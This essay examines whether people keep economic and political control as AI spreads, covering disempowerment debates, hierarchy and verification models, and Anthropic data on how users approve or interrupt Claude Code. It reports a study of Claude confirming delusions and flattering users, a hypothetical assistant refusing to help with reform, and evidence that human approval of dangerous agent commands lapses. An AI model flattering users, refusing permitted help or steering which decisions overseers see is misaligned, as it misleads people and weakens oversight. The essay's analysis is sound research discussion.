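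Shareholders also rely on courts and police to enforce their claims. Kulveit's 2026 essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* describes a property right as often just a row in a database run by a state or company. An economist who assumes that property rights are stable is therefore also assuming something about who has power. The essay cites *Capital in the 22nd Century* as an example of this mistake. Kulveit also warns that an analysis that assumes the likelier answer to each of ten independent questions, with a 60 percent chance of being right on each, has only a 0.6 percent chance of being right on all ten.

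That calculation treats the ten questions as independent and assumes that any one of them could overturn the result. In the comments on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, a reader asks for a model whose conclusions fail once AI systems can act as consumers or change what people want, and suggests that forecasts of a shrinking labour share would still hold. The reply puts the chance that Trammell's central assumptions hold at about 1 in 100, without deriving the number. The dispute makes little difference to most people, because they own very little of what becomes valuable even if property rights hold, and may lose that too if property rights fail.

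### Steering as a voter

Trammell and Patel think a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Voters could demand one, since everyone gets one vote however much they own.

Retired people offer some hope that people can keep political influence without working, since politicians in many countries are very reluctant to cut their pensions. But those governments still need the taxes and cooperation of the pensioners' working children, most of whom expect to draw a pension themselves. Nobody has yet seen how much influence voters would have in a country that didn't need their work.

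Kulveit and colleagues expect votes to count for less even if elections continue. Politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Voters would form their opinions in a culture that AI had largely produced. A government could also ignore voters without losing its tax revenue or its army.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts most of this but objects that the people at the top would keep their power. A few dozen politicians and executives control the leading countries and AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose control and could agree to prevent it, which would lead to extreme concentration of power. The essay suggests that complete disempowerment of everyone, with AI systems that do what their users want, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration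 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This difference would matter a great deal to the few dozen people at the top, but the couriers in the parcel company would lose their say either way. Even if the objection is right that humanity as a whole would not lose control, most people would, so it gives no reason to hope that the public could steer the economy by voting.

A more hopeful objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in their account all make things worse, whereas past technologies have also provoked movements, laws and changes of attitude that slowed them down. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause a sudden social break before the AI arrives.

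Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the state and culture that people would need for resistance. This doesn't show that resistance would fail, but Jedlička's mechanisms don't show that it would succeed either, since conflict could have many outcomes. Timing probably matters most. A general strike is a serious threat while machines can't replace the strikers, so that is when people can most easily win a share of AI profits. If they wait until they have lost their jobs, they will have less bargaining power, even though they will have more reason to protest.

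### An AI system for everyone

Suppose each person had an AI system that faithfully did what she wanted, which AI researchers call *single-single alignment*. Several participants in the LessWrong discussion doubt that people could then lose control by accident. If someone's AI system predicted a disaster, she would ask it what to do, and its advice might include new ways of coordinating with other people. She could also have it follow every bill in parliament, which no voter has time to do now.

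*Gradual Disempowerment* answers that even fully aligned representatives might not be able to solve problems that need collective action. For example, two countries might be deciding whether to hand military planning to AI. Each has an honest adviser who correctly warns that a country that keeps slower human planners will lose to one that doesn't. Both countries hand over the planning, though both would have preferred that neither did. Better advice helps only if it also gives them a way to make an agreement and verify it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic about such agreements because there are few important players, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI can help with verification. That is plausible for two governments or ten AI companies, but much less so for billions of people who each gain a little by letting AI take over one more task.

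Another problem is that people want incompatible things. One participant in the discussion proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI system that satisfies the preferences of unwise people won't create wisdom. If a man would rather not think about where his country is heading, an assistant that respects his wishes will talk about something else. Developers could train it to give more weight to what he would want after careful reflection, but then they would be deciding which of his preferences count, and the assistant would be steering him. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* compares this to parents changing what a five-year-old wants without deceiving her, by pointing out consequences or taking her somewhere new.

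An assistant might also be faithful only within its developer's rules. One participant in the debate imagines asking a wise and harmless assistant about gradual disempowerment. The assistant confirms that there is a problem and that the government needs massive reform, but says it can't help with anything that might destabilise a government.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the gradual disempowerment paper's claim that the problem would remain even if alignment were solved, and he finds all the known solutions horrible. This is a good reason to doubt that personal AI systems would be enough, but a public with capable, loyal AI advisers would surely be harder to sideline than one without them.

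### Trading with AI

Matthew Barnett puts the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at 1 in 3, but he is fairly relaxed about humans losing influence. Commenting on Kulveit's post about the paper, he compares people to the aristocracy. Aristocrats lost power as a class during industrialisation, but the economy grew, so many of them were no worse off and almost everyone else gained. If AI systems have aims of their own and the law protects everyone's property, people could live well by trading with them, as retired people now live on their savings.

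Another commenter asks what people would have to offer if machines were better at nearly everything. Barnett answers that they would have land, businesses and investments. The commenter points out that if AI systems earned a higher return on capital than people did, they would eventually own almost everything. Both could be right. As in the earlier example with 5 and 8 percent, people's share of wealth could shrink towards nothing while they kept getting richer, as long as the price of what they need didn't rise faster than their wealth.

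Barnett's case therefore depends on the law. He observes that the rest of society could already rob or kill any of us with little effort, and that the law protects us anyway. The other commenter replies that chimpanzees could never have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests. The law protects individuals today in large part because everyone else is about as vulnerable and wants the same protection. AI systems might want legal protection from one another, but they could have it without extending it to people.

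Barnett also disagrees about values. He thinks AI systems may deserve moral consideration, so a flourishing AI civilisation could be good even if people had little influence in it. That is a reason to mind relative disempowerment less, but it isn't evidence against the prediction that it will happen.

### Attempts to measure the loss

Kulveit and colleagues suggest looking beyond the labour share at how many major company decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, how much of the most popular culture it produces, and whether laws have become too complex for people to follow. These measures would be useful, but the first is hard to count. If a director approves a plan that her software wrote, a survey could easily record that as a human decision. None of the four measures shows what others would lose if people withdrew their work. A strike or a long public holiday would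 give a rough idea of that loss, at least over a few days.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes an estimate of how much effective influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1, from an estimate of how likely they are to lose it for good. People in a country could have a lot of influence now and still be in danger of losing it, for example if the country was about to automate its army. Scoring influence also requires a judgement about which kinds matter and whose.

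The largest dataset concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In one pattern, people asked for complete romantic messages, apparently sent them word for word, and came back for more.

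Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs of regretted or otherwise distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Both are probably underestimates, because few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret following its advice.

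In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different people were submitting ratings. The ratings are more troubling for anyone who relies on personal AI systems to protect people's interests, because users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average one. If people prefer assistants that flatter them and decide for them, companies that compete for users have a reason to supply them.

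Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both the study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the study suggests a link between the two works. Before AI competes with people on its own, teams of people and AI will compete with people who work without AI. If the teams win because they are faster, and the people in them have stopped applying their own values, more and more of the economy's work will drift away from what people want.

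The study can't show whether this is happening, because it looks at conversations one at a time and doesn't record who has power in a company or a state. Its results are nearly the opposite of what a study of economic displacement would find. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. The figure was below 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations. By this measure, an engineer who lets Claude write all her code has lost almost nothing, even though she has handed over most of her old job.

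## Whether the tasks left to people are the ones that steer

An engineer who lets AI write her code may still decide what the software should do. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that she will keep making that decision. It leaves people with the tasks in which AI's lead over them is smallest, whether or not those tasks involve such decisions.

Under comparative advantage, whether a task directs other work has no effect on who does it. Suppose AI plans a parcel company's routes 40 times as well as a person but carries parcels only twice as well, because its robots have trouble with stairs. People would then carry the parcels. If the two ratios were reversed, people would plan the routes.

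Even in the second case, there might not be enough planning work for everyone. If the company has 1,000 couriers and needs five route planners, the other 995 have to find work in which AI's lead over people is larger.

### Routine problems and exceptions

Models of hierarchy give a reason to expect the more capable party to end up on top. In the model that Ide and Talamàs (2024) build in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, a person's knowledge *z* is the share of problems she can solve alone. *Workers* try each problem first, and a *solver* helps with the ones they can't manage. Each request for help takes a fraction *h* of the solver's time, so one solver can support

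n = 1/(h(1 − z))

workers with knowledge *z*. If *h* is one half and the workers can solve 60 percent of problems alone, she can support five of them. Whatever she knows then helps with five people's problems, so knowledge is worth more in a solver than in a worker, and the most knowledgeable people become solvers. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: the routine details never reached him, and he worked on the exceptions.

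Ide and Talamàs then add a large supply of AI agents, all with the same knowledge, that can do either job. They prove that no human worker then knows more than the AI and no human solver knows less. *Basic* AI knows about as much as someone who was a worker before AI arrived, and it provides cheap routine labour. That labour needs solvers, so some workers become solvers. *Advanced* AI knows as much as someone who was a solver before AI arrived, and it provides cheap help with hard problems. This makes it profitable to hire more workers, so the least knowledgeable solvers move into routine work.

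The table applies their formulas to one of their examples, in which knowledge is spread evenly across the population and *h* is one half.

| | Problems AI can solve alone | People in routine work | People who handle exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 76% | 24% |
| Basic AI | 42.5% | 53% | 47% |
| Advanced AI | 85% | 85% | 15% |

With advanced AI, about 35 percent of people take their hard problems to an AI solver, and another 50 percent take them to a human. About 5 percent of people supervise AI workers.

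People can earn more after moving beneath an AI. Someone who can't solve any problem alone earns 0.36 units of output before AI and 0.425 with advanced AI. People between roughly the 63rd and 95th percentiles of knowledge lose income, including about four fifths of the former solvers. So pay can rise for most people while fewer people handle the hard cases.

In this model, allowing AI only to advise moves some human solvers into routine work whenever firms use it, even though the restriction might seem a good way to keep people on top. This happens because an AI that can answer questions but can't take on a problem itself competes only with solvers. The least knowledgeable people earn more than they would with autonomous AI, but total output is lower.

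A solver in this model has less power than a manager, though, because she answers the questions that come to her and doesn't choose which problems the firm takes on. Ide and Talamàs note that their model doesn't specify where the opportunities to produce come from. A person could therefore choose the problem, attempt it, and ask an AI for help, as a doctor might consult a specialist. The results are better evidence about who will be in a position to notice errors in hard cases than about who will set the aims.

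They also consider a world with more compute than opportunities to use it. In that world, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and the most knowledgeable people specialise in problems the AI can't solve. The remaining human work is all at the top of the hierarchy, but fewer people can do it as AI improves.

#### Which AI to build

People and AI often know different things. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) allows for this by modeling problems that take two kinds of knowledge to solve. Treating a patient, for example, takes both a correct diagnosis and a good conversation. Either people or machines can be at the top of the hierarchy, depending on how their knowledge compares.

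When machines are plentiful, total labour income falls if AI improves at tasks it does worse than people, and rises if AI improves at tasks it already does better. Unless people are weak at both kinds of task, workers as a group would earn most with an AI that was as bad as possible at what people do well and as good as possible at the rest. Owners of machines would earn most with an AI that was good at everything. Doing one of the remaining human tasks doesn't let a worker choose which of these directions research takes.

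### When coordinators lose their jobs first

A manager may be worse than her staff at every task they do and still be worth her salary. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas and colleagues illustrate this by including coordination skill in an example economy of 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 at both but are better at helping a team work together. A coordinator would earn 0.70 working alone, less than a coder or writer would. In a firm she earns 2.41, because her presence lets a larger team work well.

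The model separates the two contributions in the most that a firm using both people and machines will pay for a person:

pay = r × [T + κ(c − c̄)] ÷ [Tₘ + κ(cₘ − c̄)]

Here *r* is the rental price of a machine, *T* is what the person adds to output through tasks, *c* is her coordination skill, and c̄ is the firm's average. Tₘ and cₘ are the same quantities for a machine. The value of coordination, κ, is the firm's task output per member times the natural logarithm of one plus the number of members. For the same task output per member, coordination is more than twice as valuable in a firm of 100 as in a firm of six.

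The coordinators' fortunes depend on which kind of AI arrives:

| AI in the economy | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| None | earn 4.15 | earn 2.41 |
| Matches the average person | earn 2.90 | earn 1.30 |
| Beats everyone at coding and writing, coordinates no better than before | earn 0.39 | earn 0.48 |
| Coordinates well enough for firms to grow without limit, doesn't beat the best people at tasks | all have jobs | some lose their jobs |
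| Beats everyone at everything | still have jobs | lose their jobs |

In the third row, the coordinators work with teams of AI agents and earn more than the specialists, which is roughly what people mean when they predict that everyone will become a manager of AI. The last row is nearly the opposite, with one giant AI firm supplying the main market while human coders and writers sell to a small niche market because they are cheaper than compute. People still do some of the work, but no longer the job most like management.

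AI now seems closer to the third row than the last. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that a team's output grows with the number of AI agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling the team therefore raises output by only about 40 to 60 percent, which leaves plenty for a human coordinator to improve. But they also cite evidence that start-ups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than similar start-ups, and that managers make up a smaller share of their staff. Smaller firms need fewer managers anyway, so this doesn't show that AI has taken over management.

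### Work that stays human because customers want it

Some jobs may survive even if AI is better at every part of them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes a *relational sector* of goods and services whose value depends partly on the person who provides them. His examples include teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, clergy, guides and craftspeople.

He expects this sector to grow because people want more of what it produces as they get richer. He cites an estimate that rising incomes account for more than 75 percent of past shifts in spending between sectors, and changes in relative prices for the rest. He also reports that in the art-print experiment he described to Patel, being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a print by a person and 21 percent to the value of one by AI.

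Imas's essay opens with Starbucks, which cut staff and automated more of its work, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. The chief executive said that small touches such as handwritten notes on cups led customers to stay longer. Customers may value a note because a person wrote it, but management can require baristas to write them. A barista can therefore owe her job to being human and still have little say over how she does it. Imas concedes something similar when he writes that a tailor or teacher "may still be selling relational labor to capital".

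Other relational jobs give people more influence. A teacher who has 30 new pupils a year for 40 years helps shape 1,200 people, and teachers together affect what a whole generation knows and wants. This is a slow way to steer a society, but possibly an important one if teachers also choose what to teach. Nurses can notice that a hospital is neglecting its patients and refuse to take part.

This influence mostly stays within the service. If every therapist stopped work, patients would suffer, but power stations and data centres could keep running. A therapist whose clients come specifically for her can at least bargain with a clinic that wants their business. Baristas rarely have that advantage, because another friendly barista can usually replace them.

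### People who take orders from software

Software was directing people long before AI agents existed. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes a system that the cookie chain Mrs. Fields built in the 1980s. It told each store when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said it had "removed the decision-making process from the store level". The store still needed and employed a manager, but her responsibility was to execute the plan.

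People at headquarters designed that system. An AI agent can now choose the task as well. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched the website RentAHuman in February 2026. People list their skills and hourly rates there, and AI agents hire them for jobs in the physical world. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads that month, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention detected that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

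The work in the beer delivery was divided as comparative advantage would predict. The agent could notice the shortage and decide what to do about it, but it couldn't carry a crate, so people did that. People had presumably also decided to hold the convention and put the agent to work, but the agent decided to order the beer.

It is hard to tell how much of this work is real. The Decoder thought the site was probably a joke, and one early ad offered $100 to hold a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* puts registrations at nearly 600,000, but people who sign up don't necessarily get work. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. The company says on its Y Combinator page that it has since used the service for data collection and an AI-managed laundromat. These accounts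 show that agents can direct people and that many people are willing to let them, but not that many people already work this way.

A person hired by an AI agent may not know who her employer is. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no legal identity, so the contract must be with the developer, the account owner or the platform. Courts have already spent a decade arguing over whether gig-economy drivers are employees. A worker who objects to a task needs to know who has the power to change it, and the agent that gave her the instruction may not be able to tell her.

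### An essential task and an essential person

If nearly 600,000 people compete for 11,000 jobs, there are about 55 people for each job. The two figures come from different reports, so this ratio is only a rough guide. The agent may need a person for a task without needing any particular one.

The *Shapley value*, a standard rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work, shows how much this matters. Each person's share is the extra output that her arrival makes possible, averaged over every order in which the people involved could arrive.

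Suppose production needs one AI owner and any one of *n* workers. The owner's arrival makes production possible unless she comes first, when there is no worker yet. She comes first in one out of every *n* + 1 orders, so her share is

n/(n + 1).

A particular worker gets the credit only if the owner comes first and she comes second. The chance of that is 1/(n + 1) × 1/n, so her share is

1/(n(n + 1)).

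With nine workers, the owner gets 90 percent and each worker gets about 1.1 percent. The table compares this with other arrangements.

| What production needs besides the owner | Owner | Each worker | All workers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only worker who can do the task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Any one of nine workers | 90% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Any one of nine workers, who bargain as one | 50% | 5.6% | 50% |
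| All nine workers | 10% | 10% | 90% |

In every row, output is zero if nobody does the human work, so the human task has as much leverage as it can have. But a worker's share ranges from about 1 percent to 50 percent, depending on whether anyone can replace her.

Refusal works in much the same way, as it does for the parcel company's couriers. The owner can replace one objector at no cost, but nine workers who refuse together can bargain over what the company makes as well as their pay. Nearly 600,000 strangers on a website would find it much harder to act together.

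This example illustrates bargaining positions and is not a forecast of wages. If the nine workers undercut one another, each might get no more than she could earn elsewhere. A single worker with nine AI owners competing for her would get the 90 percent.

### Knowledge that others can't copy

Workers are often hard to replace because of what they know. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning couldn't work well because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot, who can't pass all of it on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn this argument into a model of ownership and ask what changes if AI can collect the knowledge.

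Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Each manager can put effort into something that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The three parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value. A manager who owns her café can keep running it if negotiations with headquarters fail, so she gets more of what her effort produces and has a reason to put in more effort. If nobody else can acquire her knowledge, headquarters can't use the café without her. Total surplus (the value produced minus the cost of the effort) is then higher if she owns the café, so control should go to the person who has the knowledge.

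Now suppose AI can learn the neighbourhood's tastes from sales data. Headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and can run the two cafés to a single plan. Whether this is better depends on two numbers:

- λ (lambda) is how many times as much a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés as when it has only hers to work with.
- α (alpha) is the fraction of the value of her extra effort that she could still produce without headquarters.

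Part of the manager's reward for extra effort is the same whoever owns the café. The rest, with the Shapley weights, is λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafés and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Her incentive is therefore stronger under central ownership when

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or equivalently λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces a higher total surplus whenever this condition holds, and can do so even when the condition fails.

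If a manager could produce 20 percent of the value alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as productive. If she could produce nothing alone, any gain from coordination would be enough. The condition is easiest to meet when the cafés depend heavily on one another and the manager can produce little alone.

Headquarters also needs the capacity to use what it learns. With *N* similar cafés, of which it can keep track of *K*, the condition becomes

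λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and the same α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort about six times as productive if headquarters can keep track of 20 cafés, but only 1.2 times as productive if AI lets it keep track of all 100. Better AI can therefore shift control to the centre even if the benefits of coordination haven't changed.

The manager may end up worse off even when the total surplus is higher, because she loses the business she could have fallen back on. The model assumes that the parties choose the ownership arrangement together, but a headquarters that already owns the cafés could take decisions away from its managers whenever that suited it.

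#### How far the centre can reach

Retailing provides some evidence. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what and how much each store would stock. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider these trends consistent with their model, but most of the change came before today's AI. A large company can also leave many decisions to its branches, so the market shares don't show whether headquarters or branches made the decisions.

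They also give reasons why some control may stay local. People can be better than AI at rare cases with little data, and laws may require a human decision on the spot. Garicano's argument about authority depends on another kind of local knowledge, what people tell only someone they trust. AI can also give local people knowledge that was held centrally. If it gave a café owner the purchasing and marketing skills of a large chain, she might no longer need the chain.

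In the café example, control moves from the managers to whoever runs headquarters. But if headquarters relies on AI to keep track of 100 cafés, the people there may have only formal authority over the plans. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that AI finds patterns no person could feasibly list. Hayek's principle that decisions belong with whoever has the knowledge could then favour leaving decisions to the AI. The café model doesn't go that far, because it gives managers ownership to encourage effort, and an AI system may need no such encouragement.

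## Whether people can judge the work they approve

The people at headquarters can still reject the AI's plan for their 100 cafés, but this right is useful only when they check the plan and know enough to judge it. AI may make both less likely, because it gives them more to check and less practice at doing the work themselves.

### Signing what comes up the line

Aghion and Tirole show how a boss can lose control of decisions without giving up the right to make them. In their model, a boss and her subordinate have to pick one of several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. The boss finds out what each project would bring with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss knows, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because a project she picked blindly could be much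 worse. So the subordinate in effect makes the decision with probability

(1 − E) × e.

Suppose he knows 95 percent of the time (*e* = 0.95).

| | Boss knows 90% of the time (E = 0.9) | Boss knows 20% of the time (E = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Boss makes the decision | 90% | 20% |
| Subordinate in effect makes it | 9.5% | 76% |
| Neither knows, so nothing happens | 0.5% | 4% |

The boss has exactly the same right to decide in both columns.

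A boss can sensibly approve a project without knowing its payoff, but the less she knows, the more her profit depends on whether the subordinate wants what she wants. Suppose she knows the payoffs with probability E, the subordinate knows them with probability e, and his favourite project gives her, on average, a share α of her best possible profit. Leaving aside the effort she spends investigating, she can expect E + (1 − E)eα of that best profit. If α is 0.9, she gets 99 percent of it when she usually knows and 88 percent when she usually doesn't, which is a tolerable loss if investigating takes a lot of effort. If α is 0.3, she gets 93 percent and 43 percent.

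In the model, the boss also scrutinizes a better subordinate less, because what she gains from knowing a little more is proportional to 1 − αe. When α is 0.9, 1 − αe is 0.55 if the subordinate knows half the time and 0.145 if he knows 95 percent of the time, so she has about a quarter as much reason to investigate. Managers would likewise have less reason to check an AI system as it improved. But the boss in the model knows α, whereas a manager has to find out how closely an AI system's aims match hers, and checking its work is one of the main ways to do that.

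When an overloaded boss gives up some control to a human subordinate, she gets more effort in return, because he puts more work into his proposals when he expects her to accept them. An AI agent presumably investigates just as thoroughly whether or not it expects acceptance, so the boss gives up control without getting any extra effort.

An uninformed boss can still use her right to refuse in one way. If some of the projects would lose her money, she can decline to sign until the subordinate proves, with evidence she can check, that his isn't one of them.

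### Doing gets cheaper faster than checking

*Verification* means checking that work is correct and does what the person who asked for it wanted. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect it to become the main limit on what an economy full of AI agents can usefully produce. They give each task two costs:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (compute × available knowledge)

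cost to verify = (expert's wage × time until the result shows) ÷ expert's experience

Eight times as much compute cuts the cost of automating a task to an eighth but does not change the cost of checking the result. An error in a line of code may show up in milliseconds, while the outcome of a venture-capital investment may take years. That delay counts as a cost because whoever approved the investment is answerable for it the whole time. Experience can lower the cost of checking, since an expert can often foresee the outcome. But if an expert with twice the experience charges three times the wage, her check costs 50% more.

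The remaining tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate many of them anyway. Suppose an unchecked task has a 1 in 100 chance of doing $10,000 of damage, and a $50 check always prevents it. The expected damage is $100, so the check is worth paying for. But if the firm bears only $2,000 of the damage and its customers bear the rest, the firm's own expected loss is $20, and it skips the check.

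All this depends on people doing the verification. A firm could instead have one AI system check another, at a cost that falls as compute gets cheaper. Catalini and colleagues answer that systems with similar training share blind spots, but their model assumes this. The worry is reasonable, but the alternative is a human checker, who also has blind spots.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before each action unless its user changed the settings. To find out how well this worked, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused, while an automated check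 blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though testers whose sessions ran that long may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The automated check let 116 of the commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Adding a person after the check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers did worse on the commands that the check missed than on the rest, so they did little to make up for its blind spots. This result may not hold for subtler mistakes, because engineers can describe a clearly dangerous command in advance, but it is much harder to describe every way a lending policy might turn away good customers.

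The experiment has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose files are at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which probably made them more careful. Anthropic was studying its own product, and published the result as it announced that it would make the automated check the default. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check or the testers would refuse a safe one. But even if engineers at work refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

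Anthropic responded by taking most of these approvals away from people. Since 14 August 2026, the automated check has been the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. Many users had already stopped approving individual actions, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. The change probably makes the work safer. But the safeguard people were supposed to provide worked better when it was automated, which makes it harder to count such approvals as human control.

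#### Actions and plans

Claude Code's users reject only 3 percent of requests to take a single action. When the agent presents a plan, they reject 39 percent.

The 3 percent doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are safe. But the gap suggests that they have more to contribute to plans. A plan describes how the agent will do what the user asked for, and she knows better than anyone what she wanted. A single command is a technical detail, and requests to approve one arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often while she is busy with something else. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, *E* is probably much higher for plans.

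However, a user who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily caught a mistake. She may prefer another approach, or may have changed her mind once she saw her request written out. The agent's plans may also be worse than its commands. The experiment slipped in dangerous commands but no bad plans, so we can't infer from it what share of bad plans people would notice.

Approving a plan also helps people set aims more than it helps them notice when the work departs from those aims. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If the agent then does something else, a developer who checked only the plan may not find out.

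### Letting it run and stepping in

Aghion and Tirole describe another arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without asking. The boss can stop him later, but doing so has drawbacks for her, so she steps in only when enough is at stake. A president who can act until parliament impeaches her works under a similar rule.

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move towards the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose as well. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of its turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

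Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. If that is right, it would be good news, because this kind of oversight is the most likely to last as people have less time for each piece of work. It would also mean that people can learn to oversee agents well through practice.

The figures also fit less reassuring explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. New users had to approve every action unless they changed the settings, so automatic approval may have risen partly because people discovered the setting. Users who found the agent unreliable may also have quit long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting users in the sample.

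In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 5 percent the user changed the requirements. Some of these interruptions are clearly supervision, but a rising interruption rate doesn't show that people catch a rising share of the mistakes. Measuring that share would require counting the mistakes they miss.

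People are also less involved in harder work. Across the agents that Anthropic's customers build on its models, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stops more often than people interrupt it. If the agent is good at recognising when it is unsure, these questions are an excellent use of a person's time. But the agent then chooses which decisions to bring to her, and it doesn't alert her to mistakes it makes with confidence.

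Most of this evidence comes from programming, where an engineer can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### Where the next checkers come from

Many of the people who now check AI's work learned to do it by hand before AI could. Catalini and colleagues worry about their successors. They call the problem the "missing junior loop": firms give AI the routine work on which junior staff used to learn, so fewer people gain the experience to check AI later. In their model, experience *S* changes each year by

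δ × Tₑ^γ × (Tₘ + σTₛ)^(1−γ) − dS.

Tₑ is time spent on education, Tₘ on routine work, and Tₛ on practice in simulations. σ measures how good the simulations are, from 0 to 1, and γ measures how much theory matters compared with practice. δ sets how fast people learn, and *d* sets how fast experience fades.

Suppose theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5) and a trainee's routine work falls from 40 hours a week to 4. Without simulations, her experience eventually settles at 32 percent of what it would have been at 40 hours. If she learns half as much from an hour of simulation as from an hour of work, replacing the lost 36 hours takes 72 hours of simulation a week, which is impractical. If she learns 90 percent as much, 40 hours is enough, but someone has to pay her while she produces very little.

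The loss depends heavily on σ being capped at 1. Elsewhere in the paper, Catalini and colleagues write that AI could create simulations that teach far more efficiently than learning on the job. If they are right, σ could be well above 1, and a month of training could expose someone to rare failures that used to take a decade to encounter. The problem would then be persuading firms to pay for the training.

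The work of today's experts produces data that helps to automate it, as in Farboodi and colleagues' model. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". An expert could refuse paid work correcting AI systems, but a competitor would probably sell the same knowledge, so she would gain little by refusing.

#### Learning with AI

The closest experimental test of the junior loop used a chat assistant. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Half of them could use an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. (The paper calls this a 17 percent reduction, but it is 17 percentage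 points, or about a quarter of the other group's score.) The gap was widest on debugging, the skill that someone checking AI's code needs most. The group with AI wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

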